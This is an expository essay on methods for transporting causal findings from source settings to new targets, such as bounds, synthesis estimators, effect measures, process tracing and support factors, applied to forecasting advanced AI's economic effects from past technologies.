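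For harder cases, Jalaldoust and colleagues sort units by how they would respond. With a yes-or-no cause and outcome, there are only four types of firm: those that succeed whatever they do, those that fail whatever they do, those that succeed only if they adopt, and those that succeed only if they don't. Hidden factors, however complicated, can affect the answer only through how common each type is and which types adopt. A computer can therefore search over the shares that match the source data, keeping the shares of response types equal wherever the diagram marks a mechanism as the same. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the resulting limits are tight, meaning the same sources and assumptions cannot support narrower ones, however large the samples.

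A rule that predicts well in two sources may still predict badly in a new target. In one simulation, a rule predicts a yes-or-no outcome from its ten causes and one other variable, which shares a hidden cause with the outcome. The rule errs 1 per cent of the time in one source and 4 per cent in the other. But the mechanism for the extra variable may change, and in the worst target that fits the evidence, the rule errs 90 per cent of the time. A rule that uses only the ten causes errs 20 per cent of the time everywhere. The safest rule uses an effect of the outcome, produced by a mechanism that stays the same, and errs at most about 5 per cent of the time.

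### Using a range to make repeated decisions

A range too wide for a forecast may still be good enough for a decision. Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses among several actions and learns from the results. Starting with whatever worked best elsewhere can be a mistake. In a simplified version of their example, patients with a hidden trait do well only without a drug, and everyone else does well only with it. In Houston 40 per cent of patients have the trait, so the drug works for 60 per cent and is the better choice. In Boston 70 per cent have it, so the drug works for only 30 per cent.

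Park and Lee's agent instead calculates a range for the average reward from each action before it tries any of them. In one of their simulated tasks, it has four actions, with ranges of roughly 0.17 to 1, 0.30 to 0.79, 0.83 to 1, and 0.29 to 0.80. It can discard the second and fourth immediately, because the highest average either could have is below the lowest the third could have.

The usual measure of success is regret, the total reward the agent loses by not always taking the best action. The 2025 paper gave a guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, which the same authors published in 2026, corrects an assumption behind the ranges and replaces both the guarantee's formula and the experimental results. It also reports that one of the original experiments did not establish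 the benefit claimed for part of the method.

The new guarantee holds only if the ranges are valid, and they are calculated as if the source probabilities were known exactly. If the diagram is wrong, the agent may discard the best action at the outset and never discover the error, because it never tries that action. The method also depends on having many rounds, whereas a government that makes one irreversible decision has no chance to learn from the result.

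### When the sources are historical technologies

All of these methods start from probabilities in each source, and most of the formulas require experimental ones, which historical records seldom contain. Suppose that in the invented record above, where firms adopted for reasons that outsiders could not observe, a fifth of the non-adopters succeeded. By the same reasoning as before, the success rate if nobody had adopted is between 0.10 and 0.60. The effect of adoption then lies between 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 and 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. A range calculated this way is always 1 wide and always includes zero, so the record alone can't establish whether the technology helped. Historians usually know more than this. For instance, if a power line reached one town years before it reached a similar one, they can compare the factories in the two towns. But they need an argument of this kind for every link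 they want to carry over.

There are also very few cases. This matters less for questions about factories, because a single technology can supply thousands of them. But for a claim about the whole economy, such as how many decades pass before productivity rises, each technology supplies only one observation. Suppose that five major technologies all took more than twenty years. Even if 45 per cent of such technologies were faster, a sample of five would all be slow about one time in twenty. This calculation overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats the five as independent, whereas telephones and electric motors spread during the same decades and through many of the same firms.

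*Symmetries and Causality* (Rabel and Runge, 2026) offers a partial way round this problem. Its theory covers data that are not independent draws, such as a single time series, and relies on mechanisms that repeat within the data. In its main example, a factory wants to replace one step of a three-step process. The factory can learn about the steps it will keep from its past output, and about the new step from tests of the new equipment. Similarly, a historian might learn how firms reorganise from the many times they have done so, even if there were only a few major technologies. However, a mechanism that has operated only once provides no repetition to learn from.

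Rabel and Runge leave selection bias aside, but it is probably severe in the history of technology, because successes leave more records than failures. Suppose that governments backed 100 new technologies and ignored 100 others, and that 30 of the backed technologies and 10 of the others succeeded. Historians write about 90 per cent of the successes and 10 per cent of the failures. A reader then finds 27 successes and 7 failures with backing, and 9 successes and 9 failures without it. Technologies seem to succeed 69 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 20 per cent. Backing seems to add 29 percentage points to the success rate, when it adds 20.

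Bareinboim and Pearl report that if both the treatment and the outcome influence which cases enter the data, no method can recover the effect from those cases without stronger assumptions. They also report that the odds ratio can sometimes be recovered when the difference in rates cannot. The odds ratio can be recovered here because whether historians wrote about a technology depended only on whether it succeeded. The odds of success were 30 to 70 with backing and 10 to 90 without, a ratio of about 3.9, and the documented cases give the same ratio. The reader could therefore learn that backing helped, but not how often technologies succeed.

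Even this doesn't work if backing affects which failures leave records. If government archives preserved records of half the backed failures, the reader would find 27 successes and 35 failures with backing, compared with 9 of each without it, and would conclude that backing did harm. A better method is to start from a list compiled before the outcomes were known, such as a patent register, and trace what happened to a random sample of its entries. Most lists of general-purpose technologies are unsuitable for this because they include only technologies that succeeded.

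## Targets outside the observed range, with new variables or with no data yet

A complete record of past technologies, including the failures, would still cover only the kinds of firm and machine that have existed so far. The transport formulas require that every relevant kind of unit in the target also occurs in the source, that both have the same variables, and usually that some data from the target is available. The simpler formulas also assume that treating one unit does not affect another. Advanced AI could violate all of these conditions at once.

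### When the source leaves out part of the target

If no plant in the source had skilled workers, reweighting could not show how much a machine helps plants that do. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transportability without positivity*, studied this failure of positivity by deliberately discarding part of a trial's data. In the original trial, 2,063 people received text messages that offered either home testing kits for sexually transmitted infections or the usual walk-in testing. The outcome was whether they took a test within six weeks. Zivich and colleagues discarded the women's data, which left 1,016 men. Of the men offered kits, 53 per cent took a test, against 21 per cent of the others, a gain of 32 percentage points. They then simulated a clinic with 1,000 patients, 57 per cent of them women, and asked how much the kits would raise testing there. They could check the answer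 against the full trial, which had included women.

One option is to estimate the effect only for the clinic's men. That estimate may be correct, but the clinic still has to decide what to offer women. A second option is to drop gender from the analysis, which assumes that men and women of the same age gain equally. Zivich and colleagues propose a third, a "synthesis of statistical and simulation models". A statistical model fitted to the trial covers the men, and a simulation model built on outside knowledge, such as other trials or a panel of experts, covers the women. Their simulation model needed only two numbers, one for how women's testing differs from men's without the kits and one for how the effect of the kits differs. They drew each number from a range of plausible values thousands of times, so the final interval reflects the uncertainty about both.

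Restricting the target and dropping gender both overestimated the benefit, because the kits helped men more. When Zivich and colleagues gave the synthesis accurate numbers, it almost exactly matched the full-trial estimate. If age is ignored, those numbers imply a gain of about 16 points for women, and so about 23 for the clinic rather than 32. The match was partly to be expected, because the accurate numbers came from the women whose data they had removed. When they reversed the signs of those numbers, the synthesis also overestimated the benefit.

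They also ran 2,000 simulated studies with a true effect of 21.7 points. The accurate outside knowledge in these studies came from a separate simulated trial that included women.

| Approach | Average error, in points | Average width of 95% interval, in points | Intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the target to men | 10.6 | 11.2 | 4% |
| Drop gender | 10.6 | 11.2 | 4% |
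| Synthesis, accurate knowledge | −0.2 | 16.8 | 98% |
| Synthesis, direction of difference unknown | 7.8 | 43.0 | 100% |
| Synthesis, wrong direction | 20.5 | 16.3 | 0% |

Restricting the target counts as an error here only because the comparison applies the men's figure to everyone. But people do read results that way, and Zivich and colleagues point out that both restrictions are then special cases of the synthesis, with the unknown difference set to zero. The restrictions therefore require a stronger assumption than the synthesis does, although they look cautious because they need no simulation model. Someone who applies electrification's delay to AI without adjustment, on the grounds that any adjustment would be speculative, is also assuming that the unknown difference is zero.

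An analyst who assumes nothing about the women can still calculate limits on the effect at the clinic. The effect is highest if every woman takes a test when offered a kit and none does otherwise, and lowest if the reverse is true. It therefore lies between −44 and +71 points, and outside knowledge is useful to the extent that it narrows this range.

### Extending a curve past the data

The part of the target with no data may also lie beyond the observed range of a continuous variable, as when an HIV trial admits only patients whose immune-cell counts fall below some threshold. In *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate* (2024), Zivich and colleagues point out that even knowing the curve perfectly inside the observed range does not determine its shape outside that range.

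For an invented example from technology, suppose that past machines took over at most 30 per cent of the tasks in any industry. Call the share s, and set output per worker without machines to 1. Two formulas for output per worker are

1 / (1 − s)

1 + s + 1.4s²

They agree to within half a per cent for every s up to 0.3, so we couldn't distinguish them using any realistic historical dataset. At s = 0.9 the first gives 10 and the second about 3. If production needs every task in fixed proportions, machine work is nearly free, and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, there is a reason to prefer the first, because each worker then needs to do only the share 1 − s of the work for each unit of output. But that reasoning may also fail at s = 0.9, for instance because the workers can't do the remaining tasks.

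Zivich and colleagues' method requires the simulation model's range of possibilities to include the right curve, but the analyst doesn't need to know which curve that is. Analysts cannot test this assumption with the source data, and more sophisticated statistics do not remove the need for it. *Comparing the performance of estimators for transporting trial treatment effects* (2026), a simulation study, included "doubly robust" estimators, which stay accurate if either of two statistical models is right. None of the estimators in the study was reliable when part of the target was missing from the source and the outcome was non-linear.

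### Knowing how causes combine

A causal graph shows which variables affect an outcome but not how they combine. In *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine* (2019), the epidemiologist Anders Huitfeldt argued that analysts who rely on Pearl and Bareinboim's selection diagrams therefore lose valuable knowledge. These analysts try to carry over the outcomes of treated people, which requires accounting for every cause of the outcome that differs between the populations. Doctors have traditionally carried over the size of the effect instead. If a trial found that homeopathy did nothing for heart disease in men, Huitfeldt wrote, an analyst using the diagrams could not extend the finding to women without measuring every cause of heart disease that differs between the sexes.

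The size of an effect is hard to carry over because there are several ways to measure it. In Huitfeldt's thought experiment, a trial in Russia assigns some people to play Russian roulette once a year. 18 per cent of the players die, compared with 1 per cent of the others. In Norway, where nobody plays, 0.5 per cent of people die each year. The problem is to predict how many would die there if everyone played.

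| Measure carried over | Value in Russia | Predicted deaths in Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of death rates | 18 | 9% |
| Odds ratio | 21.7 | 9.8% |
| Ratio of survival rates | about 5/6 | 17.1% |
| Difference in death rates | 17 points | 17.5% |

Huitfeldt argued for using the ratio of survival rates because it corresponds to something physical, the five empty chambers out of six. An analyst would need to know about the revolvers, and perhaps how often drunk players miss, but not about every other cause of death in the two countries.

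Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, replied with a version set in Los Angeles and New York. They agreed that a standard selection diagram gives no answer, since a selection node points at death. But that diagram leaves out the fact that only some causes of death differ between the cities. They therefore split the mechanism in two. Let H mean that a person would die from other causes, B that the bullet is in the firing chamber, and X that the person plays. Then

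death = H or (X and B)

Only H has a selection node, and nothing links H to B. In Los Angeles 17.5 per cent of players die and 1 per cent of non-players, so the game kills 16.5 of every 99 people who would otherwise live, or one in six. If 5 per cent of New Yorkers die without the game, the prediction for universal play is

0.05 + (1/6) × 0.95 = 0.208

This calculation needs the equation as well as the graph, so Huitfeldt was right that knowing the functional form can make such a calculation possible. Cinelli and Pearl argue for putting that knowledge into a structural model because the analyst can then see what the answer depends on. For instance, the equation implies that the game never saves anyone. If we drop that assumption but still assume that the chances of being killed or saved by the game are the same in both cities, New York's death rate lies between 16.8 and 20.8 per cent.

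A second trial can replace the assumption and also test the rest of the model. Suppose that in Chicago 25 per cent of players and 10 per cent of non-players die. The two trials give two equations for the two unknown probabilities, and the solution is that the game kills one in six and saves nobody. If only 5 per cent of Chicago's non-players had died, the solution would have included a probability of about −1.03 that the game saves someone. That is impossible, so the analyst would know that the cities do not share the mechanism.

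Cinelli and Pearl tried the method on trials of vitamin A supplements for children in Indonesia. In Aceh, 98.9 per cent of children survived without supplements and 99.2 per cent with them. In West Java, only 95.4 per cent survived without them. Cinelli and Pearl assumed that supplements never kill and that they prevent the same share of deaths in both places, and predicted 96.7 per cent survival with supplements in West Java. The trial there found 96.8 per cent, so using Aceh's 99.2 per cent as the prediction would have been 2.4 percentage points too high. One successful prediction is weak evidence for the assumptions, and Cinelli and Pearl warn that the assumptions fail where many children die of causes that vitamin A cannot affect.

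Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, turned the idea into a rule, building on a 1958 paper by the biostatistician Mindel Sheps. For a treatment that causes harm, the analyst should usually carry over the ratio of survival rates, and for one that prevents harm, the ratio of death rates. The rule assumes that the treatment works in only one direction, that the factors that make people respond to it are equally common in both places, and that those factors are independent of the other causes of the outcome. Huitfeldt and colleagues also show that the odds ratio does not, in general, stay stable even when these factors are equally common in both places. It may therefore be the wrong measure to carry to a new case, even when it can be recovered from biased records.

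The choice of which quantity to carry over from the source matters for technology too. In an invented example, 10 per cent of projects in the source fail without a new technology and 28 per cent fail with it. In the target, 40 per cent fail without it. Multiplying by the ratio of the source's failure rates gives 112 per cent, which is impossible. If the technology instead makes a fifth of the projects that would otherwise succeed fail, as in the source, the failure rate in the target is 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 52 per cent. But the true rate will be higher if bad management both causes ordinary failures and makes firms use the technology badly, and is more common in the target.

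*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) points out that anyone who knows how the game in the roulette example works can calculate New York's death rate directly. The Los Angeles trial is then unnecessary, which is the extrapolator's circle again. A trial is useful when the analyst knows how the causes combine but not how strong they are, as with vitamin A. For most historical technologies, how the causes combine is itself disputed.

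### Variables that the source never recorded

A target may also have causes that nobody measured in the source. Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf (2023), in *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models*, imagine two medical laboratories. Lab A records patients' lifestyles, blood tests and diseases. Lab B records blood tests and genes but not diseases, and wants to predict disease from these. The blood test is the only variable the laboratories share, and Guo and colleagues prove that it doesn't determine the right prediction rule for Lab B.

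Suppose Lab A finds an average disease score of 10 among patients with a certain blood result, and half of these patients carry some gene. The average could be 10 both with and without the gene, 20 with it and 0 without it, or 110 with it and −90 without it. All of these average 10 overall, so rules that fit Lab A's findings equally well can differ by any amount in the scores they predict once the gene is known.

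Stronger assumptions can make the problem solvable. If a gene that Lab A never measured affects the disease, some of Lab A's predictions will be wrong. Guo and colleagues show that, when the causes are independent and the remaining noise meets certain conditions, the pattern of these errors contains information about the strength of the unmeasured cause's effect. This requires the unmeasured cause to have varied in the source, so the method can't be used for the ability to do research, which no past technology had.

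Another response is to describe both cases more coarsely. An electric motor and an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) have few parts in common, but both are machines that take over work from people. Causal abstraction is the theory of when such a redescription is legitimate. It studies maps between causal models of the same system at different levels of detail. Roughly, intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the coarse model. So every detailed way of setting a coarse variable to some value must have the same effect on the coarse outcome.

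Suppose an analyst uses one coarse variable, "the firm installs a machine that takes over part of its work", for both motors and AI agents. Suppose also that both machines raise output by 40 per cent in firms that reorganise, but that in other firms motors have no effect and AI agents raise output by 15 per cent. The coarse variable then works for firms that reorganise, but in the others its effect depends on which machine they installed. The analyst could add a variable for whether the machine fits into existing work. But if no motor did, the source contains no machines that fit, and positivity fails.

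Whether the coarse description is good enough also depends on the outcome being predicted. It might work for predicting how long managers take to redesign a production process, if that time depends mostly on the managers. It would not work for predicting the pace of invention, because AI agents may help design better AI agents, whereas motors do not help design better motors. An analyst can always make two technologies match by describing them vaguely enough, but the resulting model may be too vague to predict anything of interest.

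*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* applies causal abstraction to transport, but it keeps the standard requirement that the source and target share the same variables and interventions, so it does not merge different variables into a coarser one. Its map leaves shared mechanisms unchanged and translates only those that differ. If an exact map exists, it carries over the results of every intervention at once, whereas standard transportability theory treats each effect separately.

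### When adopters affect one another

A firm's gain from a technology often depends on how many others have it. Suppose a firm sells 100 units. If it alone adopts the technology, it wins customers from its rivals and sells 110. If only its rivals adopt it, the firm sells 90, and if everyone does, it sells 100 again. An experiment on a few firms would show a gain of 10 per cent, but universal adoption would leave sales unchanged. A telephone, by contrast, becomes more useful as more people have one.

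*Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* deals with this by estimating three effects. The direct effect comes from changing only a unit's own treatment, the spillover effect from changing only its neighbours' treatment, and the total effect from changing both. In the example, these are +10, −10 and 0 units. The method uses an experiment in one network to estimate how outcomes depend on a unit's own treatment, its neighbours' treatment, its characteristics and its position. It then averages the predicted outcomes over the units in the target network.

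The most realistic test used a field experiment on weather insurance in rural China. Researchers had invited randomly chosen households in three regions to an information session and recorded who bought insurance. For each region, the method predicted the effects from the other two, and in five of six comparisons its interval contained the region's own experimental estimate. Its predictions of direct effects were 8.5, 6.8 and 5.6 percentage points, each within about one point of the estimates of 7.6, 7.8 and 6.6. It predicted spillovers less well. In two regions its interval contained the estimate but was wide enough to include zero, and in the remaining region it predicted 5.6 points where the experiment found −0.7.

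In separate tests with simulated outcomes on real social networks, errors were larger when the source and target networks differed more in structure, with correlations of about 0.65. An analyst can measure that difference before seeing any outcomes, so it could serve as a warning. The method also needs source units whose neighbours are treated as heavily as those of the target units. In one test, most target units had heavily treated neighbours but few source units did, and the method only partly corrected a faulty outcome model.

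That problem is likely to be severe for AI. While few firms use a technology, nobody can observe a firm whose competitors, suppliers and customers all use it. Experience with telephones may help, but only if the network effects of AI work in a similar way. Some effects also spread through wages and prices to every firm in an economy, leaving no unaffected firms for comparison.

### When the target does not exist yet

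The transport formulas often include quantities from the target, such as the share of adopters that reorganise. If the target is an economy ten years from now, the analyst has to forecast them. In the earlier example, projects succeeded with probability 0.6 at adopters that reorganised and 0.2 at the others. If the analyst can say only that between 50 and 90 per cent will reorganise, they can narrow the overall success rate only to between 0.40 and 0.56, even if everything else carries over.

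Surveys of AI adoption can stand in for some of these quantities. They can show what kinds of firm exist, how skilled their workers are and how many firms have started to reorganise. They may also reveal relationships that depend little on how capable the AI is. For example, better systems might not much change how long a firm takes to approve a new budget, at least while people still make the decision.

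Early data are a worse guide to what late adopters will do. Suppose 90 per cent of the first tenth of firms to adopt reorganise, but only 50 per cent of the rest ever will. The share for all firms is then 54 per cent, which implies a success rate of about 0.42, but using the early adopters' share would give 0.56. Early data can also make the prediction too low, because firms that adopted last year may not have had time to reorganise. Following the same firms for several years would correct for slow starts but would not make early adopters representative.

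Analysts also can't infer the effects of AI systems that don't exist yet from early data alone. A study in which AI drafts documents for an employee doesn't measure the effects of having AI run the employee's department, which is a different intervention. Present data don't cover what happens when most firms use AI, or when AI does most of the research on its successors. To estimate these effects, an analyst needs a model built on outside knowledge, as with the women in the testing trial, and has no full trial to check it against.

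*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* shows how to calculate a range without any target data. The analyst trusts a model of the source, marks the mechanisms that may change and limits how far each could move. The method finds an interval that holds for every target within those limits. As a much simplified example, suppose each dollar spent on reorganisation raised annual output by 50 cents in the source. If that figure could change by at most 20 cents, it lies between 30 and 70 cents in the target. If the analyst also knows that it can only rise, the range is 50 to 70 cents. In the paper's tests, knowing the direction of change made the intervals several times narrower in cases where the intervals were informative both with and without that knowledge.

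The tests also confirmed that the intervals contained the true answer when the limits were wide enough to include the change that had actually occurred. With a future technology, nobody knows how wide the limits need to be. If the true figure turns out to be $1.10, an interval of 30 to 70 cents is wrong. The method needs a separate judgement about how much a mechanism could change, which it then converts into a range for the outcome.

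Researchers can at least test such judgements against early AI data. Someone who believes that the mechanisms behind electrification still operate can use them to predict how today's AI adopters will fare, and compare the prediction with what happens. If the prediction clearly failed, that would show that some mechanism has already changed or that the model of electrification was wrong. A successful prediction would support the transfer only for systems and levels of adoption close to today's.

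## Comparing mechanisms case by case: process tracing and support factors

The methods described so far need a more complete causal diagram than anyone can draw for most historical technologies. Historians may know roughly how electric motors changed factories without knowing all the variables that mattered or the hidden factors that linked them. Philosophers of science and policy analysts have developed less demanding methods for such cases. The analyst writes down the main steps by which a cause produced its effect in the source case, then looks for evidence on whether each step would also work in the target case.

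The easy alternative is what Steel calls simple induction, which assumes that an effect carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. It gives no guidance once a difference turns up. Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that it is also easiest to justify in the fields people understand least, because they are aware of few differences there. With selection diagrams, limited knowledge instead makes an effect harder to carry over, since an analyst who knows little has to add more selection nodes.

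### The extrapolator's circle

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), Steel set two requirements for a better method of extrapolation. It must work even when the source and target differ in ways that affect the outcome, since they nearly always do. It must also escape the extrapolator's circle, the objection that anyone who knows the target well enough to justify a transfer hardly needs the source. People usually extrapolate because they can't study the target fully. It would be wrong, for instance, to feed humans a suspected poison.

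Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives a simple example. In the source, X affects Y through Z. To confirm that the target has the same mechanism, a researcher shows that X affects Z there and that Z affects Y. This already establishes that X affects Y in the target, so the evidence from the source adds nothing.

Khosrowi argues that reweighting runs into the circle too. Populations can differ in how common the relevant characteristics are, in how strongly those characteristics change the effect, and in which variables affect which. Reweighting corrects only for how common they are. Suppose that removing one pupil from a class raises the average test score by

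b + g × W

where W is the quality of the teacher, from 0 to 1. If b is 0.1 and g is 0.4, the gain is 0.3 points where average quality is 0.5 and 0.2 points where it is 0.25. The second figure is right only if b and g are the same in the target. To check g directly, researchers would have to vary class size there under better and worse teachers, and that experiment would reveal the effect they wanted to predict. A characteristic can even work in opposite directions in two places. Khosrowi imagines extra lessons that help pupils in one school system but hold them back in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs them.

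The transfer is circular only if the evidence needed to justify it is also enough to answer the question about the target, and often it isn't. Observers might confirm that teachers in the target give pupils more attention when classes are small, which supports the transfer, without knowing how much more the pupils learn. Steel proposes where to look for this kind of partial evidence.

### Comparing only where it matters

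In Steel's comparative process tracing, researchers first work out the mechanism in the source by looking for the distinctive marks that each stage would leave. They then compare source and target at the stages where the two are most likely to differ in ways that could make the conclusion false in the target. Where possible, they choose a late stage through which every influence on the outcome must pass, which Steel calls a bottleneck.

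Suppose the chain is

exposure → A → B → C → D → outcome

and everything that exposure does to the outcome goes through D. If exposure changes D in the target as it does in the source, then no difference at A, B or C has blocked the effect, and nobody needs to examine those stages. If D does not respond, something upstream has blocked it. The researcher still needs some other reason to believe that D leads to the outcome in the target.

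The method can show only that the cause promotes the outcome in the target, not by how much. Russo explains that Steel sets two conditions for this conclusion. All the routes from cause to outcome in the source must push in the same direction, and some members of the target population must have a mechanism with at least one route unblocked. The second condition is easy to meet. If one person in a thousand were susceptible to a poison, it would count as a cause of cancer in the whole population.

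Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from moulds that spoil food. It caused liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People who had eaten it also had more liver cancer than others, but many of them carried hepatitis B, a leading cause of the same disease. Since nobody could run the experiment on people, researchers needed to know whether humans responded to the poison more like rats or mice.

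Animals process the poison in two phases. In the first, mice, rats and humans all convert it to the same substance, and mice do so fastest. In the second, mice detoxify that substance very effectively, while rats and humans do not. Researchers who compared only the first phase might have concluded that mice were a good model, or even that they were the most vulnerable of the three.

The rat also resembled humans at later stages of the mechanism. In rat liver cells, the substance attached to DNA, and these cells had unusually many mutations of one type. The same type appeared in human cells in the laboratory. It also appeared in cancer-promoting genes of rats given the poison, but not in those of untreated rats. Steel concluded that the rat was the better model.

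According to Trott, human cells had considerably more of the substance attached to their DNA than rat cells did, so the effect in humans might be at least as large as the effect in rats. But Trott notes that the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living animals, which could account for the difference. Even if the difference is real, it implies more cancer in humans only if damaged DNA is at least as likely to produce a tumour in humans as in rats.

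### Whether the method escapes the circle, and what it can miss

Khosrowi reports that the philosopher Julian Reiss has questioned whether the aflatoxin research escaped the circle, and Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) argue in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* that it did not. Researchers knew that rats and humans process the poison alike only because they had studied both, and Howick and colleagues think the human studies made the rat studies redundant. They also object that some of the human evidence came from blood samples in a laboratory and did not involve clinical outcomes.

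These two objections conflict. If the human evidence stopped short of cancer, it could not have replaced the evidence from rats, in which researchers had observed the tumours. Studies of human cells showed how people process the poison and what it does to their DNA, and the rat studies showed what happens next in a living animal. Combining them was useful, but it assumed that the last steps are similar in both species.

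A more serious objection is that people are often wrong about mechanisms. Doctors expected certain drugs to prevent sudden death after a heart attack because they were supposed to reduce extra heartbeats. In a trial with 1,827 patients, researchers stopped two of these drugs after ten months. By then, 4.5 per cent of the patients taking either drug had died of heart-rhythm problems or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2 per cent of those on a placebo. Extra heartbeats had looked like a bottleneck, but the drugs also acted by a route that nobody had suspected. Howick and colleagues ask how Steel could be sure of having found all such routes.

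An unsuspected causal route is less of a problem when someone has already measured the overall effect in the source setting. A trial at one hospital would include the deaths from that route, though the route could still be stronger among another hospital's patients. A theory of the mechanism offers no such protection if nobody has measured the effect anywhere, as is usually the case when forecasting what an entirely new technology will do.

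Howick and colleagues add that mechanisms can work differently outside the laboratory. In the laboratory, St John's wort, a herbal remedy, activates enzymes that help break down about half of all known drugs, including many steroids. Yet in a clinical study it did not lower the level of certain steroids in the body, perhaps because something else compensated. Mechanisms can also have paradoxical effects. Epilepsy drugs sometimes cause seizures, and antidepressants sometimes make depression worse. Steel's theorem does not cover such cases, because it requires all the routes to push the outcome in the same direction. But an analyst may not know that a mechanism has opposing routes until it produces an unexpected result.

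Howick and colleagues do accept some uses of mechanisms. Benoxaprofen, an anti-inflammatory drug, did well in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients when doctors began to prescribe it. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail old people have weaker livers, so doctors should have suspected a problem. Knowing about this one stage of the mechanism was enough to cast doubt on applying the trial results to elderly patients. Justifying a transfer takes much more knowledge, because every necessary stage has to work. Comparing mechanisms is therefore more useful for raising doubts about a transfer than for justifying one, and a forecaster who uses it only to look for reasons why a historical pattern won't hold in a new case will nearly always find some.

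### Explaining the past and predicting the future

In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation, because the aim was to attribute an observed effect to one of its possible causes. Most policy questions call for predictive extrapolation, where neither the intervention nor its effect has happened yet in the target. Khosrowi argues that process tracing is much less helpful for prediction, at least if researchers rely on the statistical data that economists prefer.

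He gives the example of free bed nets, which reduce malaria if people hang them over their beds. In some places people have used them for fishing. Before giving out nets in a new region, a government would like to know that people there will hang them up and that this will reduce infections. But if nobody in the region has a net, every household has zero nets and zero nets over beds, and no survey, however large, can reveal a relation between two quantities that never vary. The government could distribute some nets first, but it would then be measuring the effect directly.

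Data on similar interventions in the target's past might help, but Khosrowi points out that using them requires assuming the old and new interventions work through the same mechanism, which is the kind of assumption the data were supposed to support.

He suggests two ways to study parts of the mechanism without triggering all of it. Researchers can test the insecticide on local mosquitoes, as others tested aflatoxin on human cells. They can also ask people what they would do with a free net. Someone who would fish with it may well say so, and local experts may know of customs that would interfere. This avoids the circle, because even many interviews would not reveal how far malaria will fall.

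Interviews can mislead because people overestimate how faithfully they will follow instructions and may say whatever they think will get them a free net. They are also poor judges of effects that don't depend on their own choices, such as whether deworming will improve their children's results at school. Khosrowi recommends asking questions in several ways and asking people about their neighbours as well as themselves. The answers can support the assumption that the mechanism works in broadly the same way in the target, and researchers can then use a reweighting formula to estimate the size of the effect there.

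Forecasting the effects of advanced AI is predictive extrapolation, so the same limits apply. Managers can probably give useful answers about who would have to approve a reorganisation and what has delayed earlier ones. Their guesses about what will happen to prices when all their competitors have the same systems are much less useful.

Some transfers may not need process tracing. Guala's *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2010) calls Steel's account the best so far but suggests there may be exceptions. Russo describes how researchers tested several sets of auction rules in the laboratory as the United States government prepared to auction broadcasting licences in 1994. The set the government adopted worked as expected. A government that writes the rules can make part of the target resemble the source, which is easier than finding out whether it already does.

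### Support factors

Trials can show that a policy worked somewhere, but Joyce and Cartwright argue in *Bridging the Gap Between Research and Practice* that they provide little basis for predicting that it will work here. One reason is that causes seldom act alone. A match lights a fire only if there is oxygen and something dry to burn. Philosophers call such conditions support factors, or helping factors. The average effect of a policy depends on how many places have its support factors, as with motors in new and old factories, and we can't tell from the average alone what those factors are.

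Which support factors matter depends on how the cause works. Hardie and Cartwright (2012), in *Evidence alone is not enough*, give the example of security cameras that reduce theft from car parks. If the cameras work by deterring thieves, they should be easy to see. If they work by helping the police catch thieves in the act, they should be hidden, and there must be enough police nearby. Someone who knows only that theft fell could install them wrongly.

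Hardie and Cartwright illustrate the danger with two policies that disappointed when governments copied them.

### Tennessee's small classes in California

Starting in 1985, a group of 79 Tennessee schools randomly assigned about 7,000 young children and their teachers to small classes of 13 to 17 pupils or ordinary classes of about 22 to 25. Pupils in the small classes did better in reading and maths, and the gains were largest among poor and minority children. In July 1996, California passed a law that paid schools $650 for each pupil in a class of 20 or fewer, from kindergarten to third grade. Classes there had averaged 29 pupils. Schools had six weeks to find teachers and rooms before the autumn term.

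The official evaluation, Bohrnstedt and Stecher's *What We Have Learned About Class Size Reduction in California* (2002), reports that the number of teachers in these grades rose by 46 per cent in three years, from 62,226 to 91,112. The share without full credentials rose from 1.8 per cent before the reform to 12.5 per cent in its second year, and most of these teachers went to the schools with the most disadvantaged pupils. Schools also turned libraries and laboratories into classrooms and took space from special education, music and childcare. Hardie and Cartwright conclude that the policy failed because California lacked two support factors, good teachers and spare rooms.

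Much of this was foreseeable. Reducing classes from 29 pupils to 20 takes 29/20 = 1.45 times as many teachers, which is almost exactly the increase that followed. *How to tell when efficacy will NOT translate into effectiveness* (Thompson 2009) distinguishes obstacles that already exist in the target from those that the policy itself creates. The policy's designers should find the second kind easier to predict, since they know what they are about to do. The Tennessee experiment involved too few schools to strain the supply of teachers, so its results could not have revealed this problem. But in autumn 1996, shortly after the law passed, McRobbie was already asking in *Smaller Classes Aim to Launch Early Literacy* whether a small class with a brand-new teacher was better than a large one with a veteran.

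McRobbie also noticed that California's new small classes were nearly as large as Tennessee's ordinary ones. Both states cut classes by about nine pupils, Tennessee from roughly 24 to 15 and California from 29 to 20. The Tennessee result is relevant to California if the benefit comes from the size of the reduction, but if the benefit appears only when classes fall to about 15, California did not try the policy that worked in Tennessee.

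The reform may not have failed. Bohrnstedt and Stecher called their findings on achievement inconclusive. In 1998, third-graders in small classes scored slightly higher than others, and they were still ahead a year later, after moving to larger classes. By 2001, almost every class was small, which left no comparison group. Test scores were rising across the state, but the increases did not correspond to the number of years pupils had spent in small classes. The advocacy group Class Size Matters (2015) quotes a 2009 paper by Jepsen and Rivkin, who found that the reform had raised achievement and saw little sign of a lasting fall in teaching quality.

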